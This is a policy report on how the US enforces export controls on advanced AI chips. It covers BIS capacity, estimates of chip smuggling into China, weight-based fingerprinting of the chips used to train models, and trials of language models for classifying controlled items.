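# Using AI to Enforce Trade Restrictions Across Borders and to Slow the Spread of Advanced AI

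## How export controls on advanced AI work and who enforces them

An export control is a law that requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad, or forbids sending them at all. Since 2022 the United States has used such laws to keep the most powerful AI chips away from China and some other countries. These chips are data-centre processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that companies use to train and run large AI models. Smugglers and middlemen widely evade the controls, and the agency that enforces them is small. This report covers whether AI tools, such as language models that read shipping papers or programs that search trade data for front companies, can help governments enforce trade controls together. It also covers whether technical measures, such as location checks on chips or limits built into the hardware, can slow the spread of advanced AI across borders.

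AI can be both a tool for enforcing trade restrictions and the thing being restricted, and the two roles are easily confused. Export control law covers AI only as something to restrict. It restricts chips, the servers that hold them, and some of the related software and technology. AI matters as a tool later, when officials have to make sense of the licences, declarations and company records that the law produces.

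### Exports, numbers, licences and lists

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses and polices exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations, cover exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. Shipping a server full of Nvidia chips from California to Singapore is an export, and sending it on from Singapore to Malaysia is a re-export. If the Malaysian owner then hands it to another firm in Malaysia, or puts it to a different use, that is an in-country transfer, which can need US permission even though the server stays in the country. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a law firm alert in the National Law Review, describes a US rule of November 2026 under which chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need a new authorisation if the operator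 changes whom it serves with them.

US law claims jurisdiction over sales between two foreign companies on foreign soil. The system depends on this claim, which is also its weak point because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has no police powers in countries such as Malaysia.

Whether a transfer needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and how they will use it. The item is identified by a control-list number, called an ECCN in US law. AI chips fall under 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The first digit gives the broad category, with 3 for electronics and 4 for computers, and the letter A marks physical goods, while E marks technology. Exporters normally work out the number themselves. The licensing rules for a chip can also change. BIS restricted Nvidia's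 H20 in 2025, after a period in which exporters could send the same chip abroad without a licence.

A licence is permission for particular transactions, usually with conditions. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial, under which officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to, to case-by-case review. The conditions, printed in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, show how much a licence can require. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States for use there. Production for China may not take factory capacity away from American buyers. The recipient must also run strict know-your-customer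 checks (on who a buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the goods) so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely. BIS can verify the first condition from the seller's books, but the last depends on the diligence of a company in China.

Export controls also use lists of restricted buyers. The best known is the Entity List, which names foreign companies and institutions to which exporters may not send controlled items without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 142 names in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025, and between April and December of that year it granted only 16 new licences for sales to listed companies. BIS compares this with more than 2,100 under the previous administration, but the comparison is between nine months and four years, and the report has an obvious political purpose. A listed firm can avoid the restrictions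 by buying through a new company that is not yet listed. The rules for AI chips therefore also consider ownership, and exporters need a licence to sell to a firm whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the firm itself is located. Enforcing this rule still requires someone to identify the parent.

Other states have their own systems, which several multilateral regimes loosely coordinate. The main regime for this kind of good is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which about forty states agree on common lists of arms and dual-use items. Each state writes the lists into its own law, issues its own licences and enforces the rules itself, and no common body can overrule its decisions.

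### One chip on its way to a data centre

Nvidia designs a chip in California, a factory in Taiwan makes it, and a packaging company, often also in Asia, connects it to its memory. US law can apply to the chip even if it has never been in the United States, because the factory uses American technology and tools to make it.

Enforcement starts at the factory. Under US rules, a chip factory or packager must presume that certain advanced logic chips belong under 3A090.a, the controlled class, unless it can overcome that presumption. In an April rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) described three ways to do so, which depend on whether BIS has approved the designer or the packager, or whether the designer meets set criteria. The November rule then narrowed these options, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)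 explains. The presumption is meant to stop an unknown design house from ordering AI chips in Taiwan just by assuring the manufacturer that they are something else. Because so few factories can make such chips, this is probably the easiest stage to monitor.

After that, the chips can take several routes to the customer. Bruna Avellar, an independent researcher, and Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describe these routes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a guide for policymakers. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy from companies that build the chips into servers, such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo or Gigabyte. Still others go through distributors, only a few of which are large. Distributors mostly sell to resellers, which are small, numerous and spread around the world. The end customer is a data centre,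 which may use the chips itself or rent them out.

Governments can see only part of this trade. When goods leave the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder must first file the shipment's details electronically, and BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs can all read the filing. A server that a company assembles in Taiwan and sends straight to Malaysia does not pass through an American port, so there is no such filing. BIS would learn of it from a licence application, if the sale needed one, or by asking. Taiwanese customs has the export declaration and Malaysian customs has the import declaration, but both rely on the firm that filled them in to be truthful. If a Malaysian reseller then sells the server to a data centre across town, no customs office has a record of that sale.

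BIS has the quantities and end users listed in licence applications and export filings. But as Avellar and Grunewald point out, these records add up what companies have shipped over time, and an inspector cannot use them to work out how many chips should be in a given building today. The general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. An AI tool that reads export papers faster than a clerk would still lack this information, because the missing documents were never written.

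Liability also weakens along the resale chain. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller has sold their product on, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert it. Diversion means moving a controlled item to a place, buyer or use that its licence or the law does not allow. Knowledge can be shown without a written admission. Warning signs in a transaction, which BIS calls red flags, create a duty to inquire, and a seller may not "self-blind" by deliberately avoiding the facts. Still, a builder that sells to a respectable distributor, sees nothing odd and asks the usual questions has done its part, even though its server may be in Shenzhen three sales later.

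The foreign reseller who made the last sale has also broken US law because, in the official phrase, "the law follows the goods". BIS can impose a civil penalty on such a firm without anyone's consent. To arrest its owner, the Justice Department needs an indictment and then extradition by another government. Tracing the chips through the firm's books is harder still, and Avellar and Grunewald think it may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments. They conclude that document checks are mainly useful for confirming that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries do not themselves sell to prohibited customers. This leaves out the resellers, the part of the chain where ownership is hardest to follow.

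In the largest criminal case so far, US prosecutors in March 2026 charged three men connected with Super Micro, including a co-founder who sat on its board, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through cut-out companies in Southeast Asia. If the charges hold up, then from the start people at the server builder, rather than an obscure reseller, had "knowledge" that the servers were bound for China.

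### The size of the enforcer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025, according to its annual report. An end-use check is a visit or inquiry to confirm that an exported item is where, and with whom, it should be. The total covers every kind of dual-use item, from laboratory equipment to aircraft parts. Only 54 checks took place before shipment, when a bad result can still stop the sale. BIS handled about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, so it made roughly one pre-shipment check for every 565 applications (the two periods overlap but do not match). Export control officers at US embassies and consulates did about 88% of all the checks.

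A check also has limits that more staff would not remove. It establishes only where a server was on the day of the visit, and inspectors can be fooled. The Super Micro indictment alleges that the conspirators set up non-working replicas, with copied labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers that had already gone to China.

BIS has grown, but from a low base and partly for reasons other than AI controls. *Export Controls* (2025), by the congressional watchdog GAO, reports that BIS had 403 funded positions in fiscal 2013 and 585 in fiscal 2024, while its funding roughly doubled. More than half of the new money came in 2022 and 2023, and BIS spent it mainly on controls against Russia after the invasion of Ukraine and on a new office for the security of communications technology. BIS also runs tariff investigations and restrictions on foreign software in cars. GAO found that BIS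 had no long-term workforce plan and had last tried to make one for the whole bureau in 2016.

GAO also found that the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which review licence applications alongside BIS, lack ready access to all the relevant information, which is spread across several classified and unclassified systems. This matters for AI tools because software that looks for patterns across licence files needs access to those files. GAO recommended that Commerce fix the access problem. Commerce agreed, but told GAO in December 2025 that it did not plan to respond further.

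Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Final FY26 CJS Minibus Summary*, and the administration asked for $450 million for 2027. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the enforcement budget would rise from $122 million to $301 million and fund 370 more posts, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq (2026). In April the figure was 290 posts, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Kessler argued that investigators already have more cases and leads than they can handle. If so, AI tools that produce more leads would not help much until someone can follow them up.

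Congress has not yet granted the request, but House and Senate committees, both under Republican majorities, have drafted bills with large increases for BIS. The House committee approved the full $450 million on 13 May 2026, by 32 votes to 28 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). A Senate committee draft of 12 November has $414,189,000 (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). By late November the House had passed three of the year's twelve spending bills and the Senate none, according to the law firm Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). Federal agencies were running on a stopgap at largely 2026 levels that expires on 11 December, which leaves BIS with roughly the money it had last year. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*,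 reported on 30 November that another stopgap was the most likely outcome, with senators talking of February or March. Akin points out that this would leave the major spending decisions to the Democratic majority that takes over Congress in January. Avellar and Grunewald think even the full $450 million would not close the gap between BIS's resources and its task.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves in fines. Recent totals make that seem plausible, but much of the money comes from a few large cases. BIS reports about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in calendar 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024, while indictments rose only from 112 to 162. One $95 million settlement, with the design-software company Cadence, made up nearly nine-tenths of the $108 million in civil penalties for 2025. In February 2026 Applied Materials,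 which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, settled for $252 million.

Both are American companies with a great deal to lose, and neither case was about AI chips. Fines of this size may well push other large exporters to comply, but they are weaker evidence that BIS can catch a shell company in Southeast Asia that exists for six months and owns nothing. Avellar and Grunewald look to private exporters and auditors for much of that work because BIS cannot do it alone.

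### Four things that can spread

So far the controlled item has been a chip, which is the easiest case because a chip is a physical object with a serial number, comes from a handful of factories, and has to be carried across a border. Advanced AI can also spread in three other ways, and the law treats each differently.

A company in Shanghai can gain access to compute, the amount of calculation available to train or run models, by renting time on chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing anything. For years BIS advised that renting out computing capacity lay outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the November 2026 rule, which restricts chips for data centres that sell significant capacity to Chinese companies, as a major departure from that advice.

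Another is model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has them and enough compute can run the model, and they can be copied with a file transfer. In January 2025, the United States introduced a control-list number for the weights of advanced models, 4E091, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the number, as Holland & Knight note. Developers can also lawfully publish their weights for anyone to download, after which there is no shipment to license.

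The last is know-how, meaning what engineers understand about designing chips, building large clusters and training models on them. Export law covers some of it, since the controls on AI chips extend to associated technology such as design data. Much of the rest spreads through published papers, which the regulations don't cover, and through people who change jobs. A developer can also acquire some of a rival model's abilities by training its own model on the rival's outputs, which is called distillation and requires neither the rival model's weights nor the people who made them.

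The four depend on one another, which is why controls on chips matter for the rest. Weights are useless without compute to run them, and knowing how to train a model is of little use to a laboratory without the chips to do it. But training a leading model takes a very large number of chips for months, whereas a single server can run many already published models. A ban on selling AI chips to a country therefore hinders people there who want to build the next model much more than those who want to use an existing one.

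## Diversion: how much happens and how it is known

How much a ban on AI chip sales hinders its targets depends on how many chips reach them anyway. Nobody knows that number, and the upper end of the main estimate for China is more than five times the lower end. People who try to count the chips work mostly from court papers, customs records and news investigations, and since November 2026 they have also used the published models of Chinese AI companies.

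### What counts as diversion

A shipment or sale is diversion if the licence or the law does not allow the place, buyer or use, and the route is only a clue. Sending a server from Taiwan through Singapore to a licensed customer in Malaysia is transshipment, or shipping through a third country, which is legal. If the Malaysian customer then sends it to Shenzhen without a licence, that is diversion. An in-country transfer can also be diversion, for example when the owner sells the server to a local subsidiary of a Chinese company without the licence that US law requires.

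Many of the advanced Nvidia chips in China arrived lawfully, so their presence there does not prove diversion. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, reports in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth of the H20 before Washington restricted it in April 2025. Nvidia had designed that chip to fit the earlier rules. The United States also now allows sales of the more powerful H200 to China and takes a quarter of the proceeds, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* (2026).

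Rented compute is a separate case because no chip moves and such renting was generally lawful until the rule of November 2026. Epoch counts only hardware that smugglers physically took into China, so its figures exclude rented chips. They also exclude a server sold without a licence to a Chinese-owned firm in Malaysia, although that sale is diversion too.

Diversion can also happen long after a sale that looked proper. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relayed a report about the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. Unnamed sources said that chips were installed in data centres in countries where their sale was legal, passed inspection there, and then were shipped to China in pieces. Nvidia dismissed the story, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*.

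### Why every total rests on a guess

Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators have found 100,000 diverted chips. If they find half of all diverted chips, the total is 200,000. If they find one in ten, it is 1,000,000. The calculation is a single division:

total diverted = chips detected ÷ detection rate

Nobody can observe the detection rate, because measuring it would require knowing the total amount of diversion. Tax authorities can estimate how much evasion their ordinary methods miss by auditing a random sample of returns, but nobody inspects a random sample of the world's AI servers.

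This also makes trends hard to interpret. If prosecutors find twice as many smuggled chips as the year before, smuggling may have doubled, or investigators may have improved. The count of detected chips can also be too high, because some allegations are false and some diverted chips never reach China.

### Prosecutions and missing inventory

Journalists produced the first public evidence of large-scale chip smuggling. Gregory Allen said in written testimony to the US House science committee that there was no public evidence of it before October 2023, but that industry sources described large operations by early 2024. In mid-2024, reporters at The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each of which offered evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

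Epoch's list of reported cases from 2024 and 2025 includes twelve in which chips left legitimate channels. Together, these cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same total performance. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, explains that the conversion divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100. This ignores differences in memory and in the links between chips, which also matter for training.

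Two of the twelve cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the compute on the list.

Epoch converts the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro indictment into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment gives a firm figure only for the $510 million of servers that reached China in April and May 2025. It also describes most of the servers that the front company ordered as diverted, so Epoch's model assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion reached China. The indictment's allegations, including the claim that the men deceived inspectors, have yet to be tested in court.

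According to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia then catalogued the company's servers at its data centres and found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips. Epoch counts the difference of 50,000 as allegedly diverted, but its model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China. This is weaker evidence than an indictment, because some of the chips could have been in warehouses or in transit, and Nvidia has a commercial interest in the result of its own count. Tim Fernholz reports in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* that both the United States and Singapore have investigated Megaspeed.

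The remaining ten cases total about 30,000 H100-equivalents. The Hao Global case, one of the best-proven, includes a plea deal and involves 1,776 chips. The best-proven cases are small compared with the largest ones, which are unproven.

Prosecutions also lag behind events. Epoch notes that the public learned of the case long after BIS put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the front company. Other investigations of similar size may be under way now, in which case the 2025 list omits cases that the authorities already know about.

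### Statistical estimates

Epoch estimates the amount of diversion in two separate ways. The first starts with the list of cases, discounts it for false or overstated allegations, and divides by a detection rate. The second starts in China, where selling these chips is legal and sellers advertise fairly openly, and multiplies the number of sellers by the amount each one sells.

Epoch's case-based estimate assumes a median detection rate of about 25%, based on research that puts detection at about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. Epoch prefers these comparisons to drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also exposes the earlier shipments. This is reasonable, but it is still an analogy. The report's main text gives a plausible range of 10% to 80%, while one of its notes gives 10% to 60%. Before any discount for false allegations, 282,000 detected H100-equivalents would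 mean a total of about 350,000 at 80% detection and 2.8 million at 10%.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist developed the seller-based method for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Where sellers gave their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and individual-card listings about 400, which implied around 100,000 H100s in total as of December 2024. Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers have reasons to exaggerate, and two brokers may advertise the same server.

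In its version for 2024, Epoch assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each moving between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the two low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the two high ends gives 1.8 million. Both extremes are unlikely, but the wide range shows how uncertain an estimate based on the raw observations is. Epoch then scales the result up, assuming that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through brokers a reporter could find.

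| Estimate | What it covers | Middle value | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | chips, 2024 only | 140,000 | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | H100-equivalents, to end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from cases | H100-equivalents, to end of 2025 | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from sellers | H100-equivalents, to end of 2025 | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
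| Epoch AI, combined | H100-equivalents, to end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Aqib Zakaria's estimate for ChinaTalk projects the CNAS figure for 2024 forward, and Epoch's seller-based estimate reuses the CNAS method and some of its numbers. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical broker sells, the error affects most of the table.

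Epoch's combined range is also probably too narrow. Epoch averages random draws from its two estimates, which narrows the range, but this is justified only to the extent that the errors in the two estimates are independent. Five of the cases appear in both. Epoch also can't tell how many of the chips in the billion-dollar black market that the Financial Times described in mid-2025 were in the servers covered by the Super Micro indictment.

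Epoch writes that the true total is almost certainly above 300,000. Its own model supports less certainty, since the combined range starts at 290,000 and the case-based range at 180,000. If the missing Megaspeed chips are in a warehouse, the alleged total falls from 282,000 to about 171,000, and Epoch's claim then depends on how much smuggling has gone undetected.

Still, the estimates suggest that smuggling is large enough to matter. Epoch's middle value would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. Smuggled compute grew from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because smugglers moved to Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell chips. The number of chips grew less, from 169,000 to 280,000. Fernholz credits Epoch with a figure of about two million chips for the two years, nearly twice the top of the range for chips in the April report. That figure warrants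 caution unless Epoch publishes the method behind it.

### Trade and procurement records

Researchers can use documents to trace routes that they can only assume in statistical models. Mishel Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026), a report for the Washington non-profit C4ADS, draws on Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. The procurement records show that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. They bought the chips as part of multimillion-dollar contracts, through companies without the usual credentials. Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.

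The trade data show that 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Kondi also traced the owners of Megaspeed and found a network of companies and people who may have ties to China, but this does not show who controls the firm.

The $13.4 million in shipments is about 0.5 per cent of the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro indictment. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because the procurement search covered six months and the counts include only chips that a document names. The shortfall is probably not random, because careful smugglers don't describe servers truthfully on customs forms, and private AI companies, unlike universities, don't have to publish their purchases. The records are good evidence that these routes exist and that public institutions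 use them, but they can't be used to estimate the total.

According to Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, Reuters reviewed more than 150 Chinese tenders, investment plans and other documents for an investigation in November 2026. It found data-centre projects worth over 23 billion yuan (about $3.2 billion) that depend on Nvidia chips. A plan to buy chips is weaker evidence than a delivery, and the value of a data-centre project generally includes more than its chips.

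Another approach compares what two countries record about the same trade. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page summarises a September 2026 analysis by Isabel Juniewicz, who also wrote the April report. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch calls the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but lawful trade also produces such gaps. Customs offices usually record imports by the country where the goods were made and exports by the last destination they know of. A Malaysian-made server that passes legally through Hong Kong can therefore appear in China's figures as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysia's as an export to Hong Kong. The comparison also depends on accurate Chinese customs declarations, which smugglers may falsify, though an importer who breaks no Chinese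 law has less reason to lie to Chinese customs than to Malaysian customs.

### Traces of the chip in a published model

On 12 November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a non-profit called Unemployment Labs, published a method that looks for evidence of restricted chips in finished AI models. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and DePue reported that the weights of six models contain traces of Blackwell chips, which US companies may not send to China without a licence. The models are DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, MiniMax's M3 and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash.

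The method depends on how software sets a model's weights before training. It fills them with random-looking numbers from a formula that always gives the same sequence for the same starting number, called the seed. A graphics chip splits this work among many parallel workers, and the number of workers determines where each value lands. Markus Kasanmascheff gives DePue's simplified example in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. With 48 workers, the first one puts three numbers at positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 workers, the same numbers land at 1, 41 and 81.

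Real chips have far more workers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using...*, Nvidia's older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, has 132 processing units with 2,048 workers each. Blackwell chips have 148 or 152 such units, depending on the version. A Hopper chip therefore has 270,336 workers, and a Blackwell chip has 303,104 or 311,296.

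Training overwrites most of the starting values, but some survive, for example in rows of weights for symbols that never appeared in the model's training data. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for one that reproduces the surviving values. A search that large will turn up some good-looking matches by chance, so he estimated that the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above random. The best matches for the six models were 49 to 1,385 standard deviations above random.

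He then ran the standard software on physical chips. A Blackwell B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash bit for bit, and an H100 reproduced the surviving values of DeepSeek's older V3. Neither chip could reproduce the other model's rows, and changing the seed by one broke the match. A rented GB200, another Blackwell version, reproduced all 13 surviving rows of Kimi K3.

DePue also applied the method to 24 models whose developers had said publicly what hardware they trained on, and according to the Financial Express it agreed with the developer every time. The traces identify the chip that created a model's starting values, but a developer could create those on one machine and train on another. According to DePue's report, the evidence "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training" (quoted in The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models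 to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, 2026). The agreement across the 24 models makes that inference more plausible for the others, although a company with something to hide may behave differently.

The method also detects older chips where it should be able to. An article on the Vietnamese news site Soha, *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), reports that the latest models DePue examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun carry Hopper traces. These traces are nearly useless for export control because the H800, H100 and H200 all leave the same pattern, and Washington has treated these chips differently at different times.

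AMD's MI300X chip could also explain the Blackwell traces. It can be set to use only 148 or 152 of its 304 units, and DePue confirmed on a physical chip that this gives the same layout. He ruled out AMD for V4-Flash because AMD and Nvidia chips round some results differently. Of 377 surviving values where the two makers disagree, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. He calls AMD very unlikely for the other five models, since someone would have had to configure a whole cluster in this odd way. The United States also restricts those AMD chips, so using them would do little to clear the companies.

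Outside checking was limited in the days after publication. According to Soha, DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed his results, but he has not named them, and by 14 November no outside group had repeated the full tests on physical chips. The public files covered five sets of weights and lacked V4-Pro and K3.1-Pro. The Vanguard found no comment from the four companies in the sources it reviewed. Anyone with the right chip and a copy of the weights can check the exact matches, so independent confirmation should be easy to get.

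DePue's estimates of how many chips the companies used are much weaker. He estimates that the five largest training runs used a total of about 12,000 Blackwells, but this figure depends on guesses about training time and efficiency. His range for V4-Flash runs from 250 to 4,500. Epoch's case list implies that one Blackwell is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so 12,000 Blackwells would be about 30,000 H100-equivalents, under 5% of Epoch's middle estimate for smuggling. The fingerprints are therefore compatible with almost any of the totals in the table above.

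The traces also don't show where the chips were. A B300 leaves the same trace in Shenzhen as in Malaysia, whether DeepSeek bought it, rented it or received it from a smuggler. Since renting abroad was generally lawful when these models were trained, a Blackwell trace alone can't show that anyone broke the law.

Claims about where the chips are come from sources other than these traces. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Blackwell GB300 chips and had used GB300s in Thailand. The traces in Kimi K3 are consistent with either claim. In February a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek's Blackwells were believed to be in Inner Mongolia and that the company was expected to remove technical signs of American chips before releasing its model, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and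 Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. DeepSeek released V4-Flash with the traces still in it. DePue found none in its successor, V4.1-Flash, and the reason is unknown.

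## Classification: can language models decide what is controlled?

Before an official can call a shipment diverted, someone has to establish that the law controls the item in it. Classification means reading a product's technical description and finding the control-list entry that fits, or concluding that none does. Much of this work is comparing texts, so it is an obvious job to try on a language model. In the example below, the product to be classified is an AI server, so AI is both the tool and a target of the restrictions.

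Under US rules, an item that no entry on the control list describes is "EAR99", and exporters can usually ship it without a licence. An exporter that is unsure can ask BIS for an official classification, but BIS warns that this does not establish whether the item is subject to its regulations. It also warns that its advice that a licence is likely does not bind it to issue one.

### One server, by hand

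Suppose a company wants to export a server containing eight Nvidia H100 chips. The official starts with the chip, because the entry for the server depends on it. In October 2023 the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the AI chip entry, 3A090, around two paragraphs, .a and .b, which depend on two numbers:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

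performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

A chip falls under 3A090.a if its total is at least 4,800, or if its total is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. Slower data-centre chips can fall under 3A090.b, for example if their total is at least 2,400 and their density is at least 1.6. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its total is about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 threshold. One such chip is enough to put the server under the computer entry, 4A090.a.

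The official still has to check the encryption entries, because servers usually encrypt data. One of these entries, 5A992, covers mass-market products that exporters may send to most countries without a licence. An official who stopped at 5A992 would release the server. To prevent this, the 2023 rule added .z paragraphs to nine entries, including 5A992, for products that also reach the AI chip limits.

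A small difference in one number can change a chip's classification. Nvidia's H20 performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a total of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. If it were 1.4% faster, it would fall under 3A090.b. Reading the wrong line of a datasheet could also lead to the wrong classification. Chip makers often advertise a speed that assumes many of the numbers being multiplied are zero, which can be twice the ordinary speed that the rule uses. Doubling the H20's total would wrongly put it in 3A090.b. Adding up the chips in a server would be a worse mistake, since the limits apply to each chip separately. Eight H20s add up to about 18,900, which would wrongly suggest 3A090.a.

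A program that reads the control list perfectly can still be wrong about whether a licence is needed, because BIS can also require one by writing to a company directly. It did this with Nvidia over the H20 in April 2025, when the chip was still below the published limits. Mayer Brown (2026) discusses a more unusual letter from June 2026, in which the Commerce Department required a licence for named AI models. According to the law firm, the letter may set a precedent, because Commerce had not previously controlled a model as such, as distinct from its weights or source code.

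### The same steps with a language model

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, is building a tool that follows roughly the same steps. According to PNNL's *Assisted Export Control Compliance*, the tool first turns a product's documents into structured data, then searches the control list for entries that might apply. It tests these entries with explicit logical rules and by comparing meaning, then gives an export control specialist a set of candidates.

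For the H100 server, the structured data would include the chip's speed and area. The search should find 3A090, 4A090 and 5A992. An ordinary program can then do the multiplication and compare the result with 4,800, so the language model doesn't have to do arithmetic. The language model is more useful for criteria expressed in words, such as whether a company designed or marketed a chip for data centres. PNNL's project page gives no accuracy figures.

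The tool also needs the current text of the list. A model trained in 2025 might still cite 4E091, the entry for model weights that BIS has since removed. Entries also change in small ways. BIS amended 3A090 in January 2025 and had to publish a correction, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), within a month.

### The IAPS experiment

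In August 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published a small test of this idea, *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*. Researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 some example questions and a tool for looking up federal regulations. They added no other software around the model and tested no other models. They judged the answers qualitatively, so the test has no accuracy score.

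The answers were promising. In one, the model combined the control list with definitions from another part of the regulations. In another, it identified an item from a physical description of some components. It also converted units correctly and identified an Nvidia Vera Rubin accelerator board from a picture alone. From the name of a chip-making machine made by the Dutch company ASML, it recognised that the machine was a controlled extreme ultraviolet lithography tool, even though a researcher had mistyped the model number.

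One weakness IAPS describes is that some questions contained hints that the model used. In one case the item description gave exactly the parameters that a control-list entry specifies, and the model used the match. A real datasheet contains pages of other figures, and finding the relevant one is a large part of classification.

The ASML result is also less impressive than it looks, because the model did not appear to search the web and so probably knew the machine from its training data. Officials need little help with famous products. IAPS points out that BIS has already settled the classification of items it regularly licenses, and that the requests that need work concern rarer or more ambiguous items. A test on well-known chips and lithography machines cannot show how well the model would classify an obscure sensor from a small manufacturer.

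Results on a related task, assigning US tariff codes, give some reason for caution. *ATLAS* (2025) tested language models on these codes, which customs officers use to set duties, and reported only 40% accuracy on the full ten digits. That result is more than a year old, and newer models may do much better. Tariff codes also differ from export control numbers, because every imported product has one and many depend on fine commercial distinctions. Still, the result shows that a model can seem competent on a few examples and fail on most items in a large test.

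IAPS argues that the acceptable error rate in classification is zero. It also argues that checking a classification takes as much effort as making one, so having people review a model's classifications would save no labour. A useful model would therefore have to be at least as reliable as a licensing officer. This is a lower standard than zero errors, since officers presumably make mistakes.

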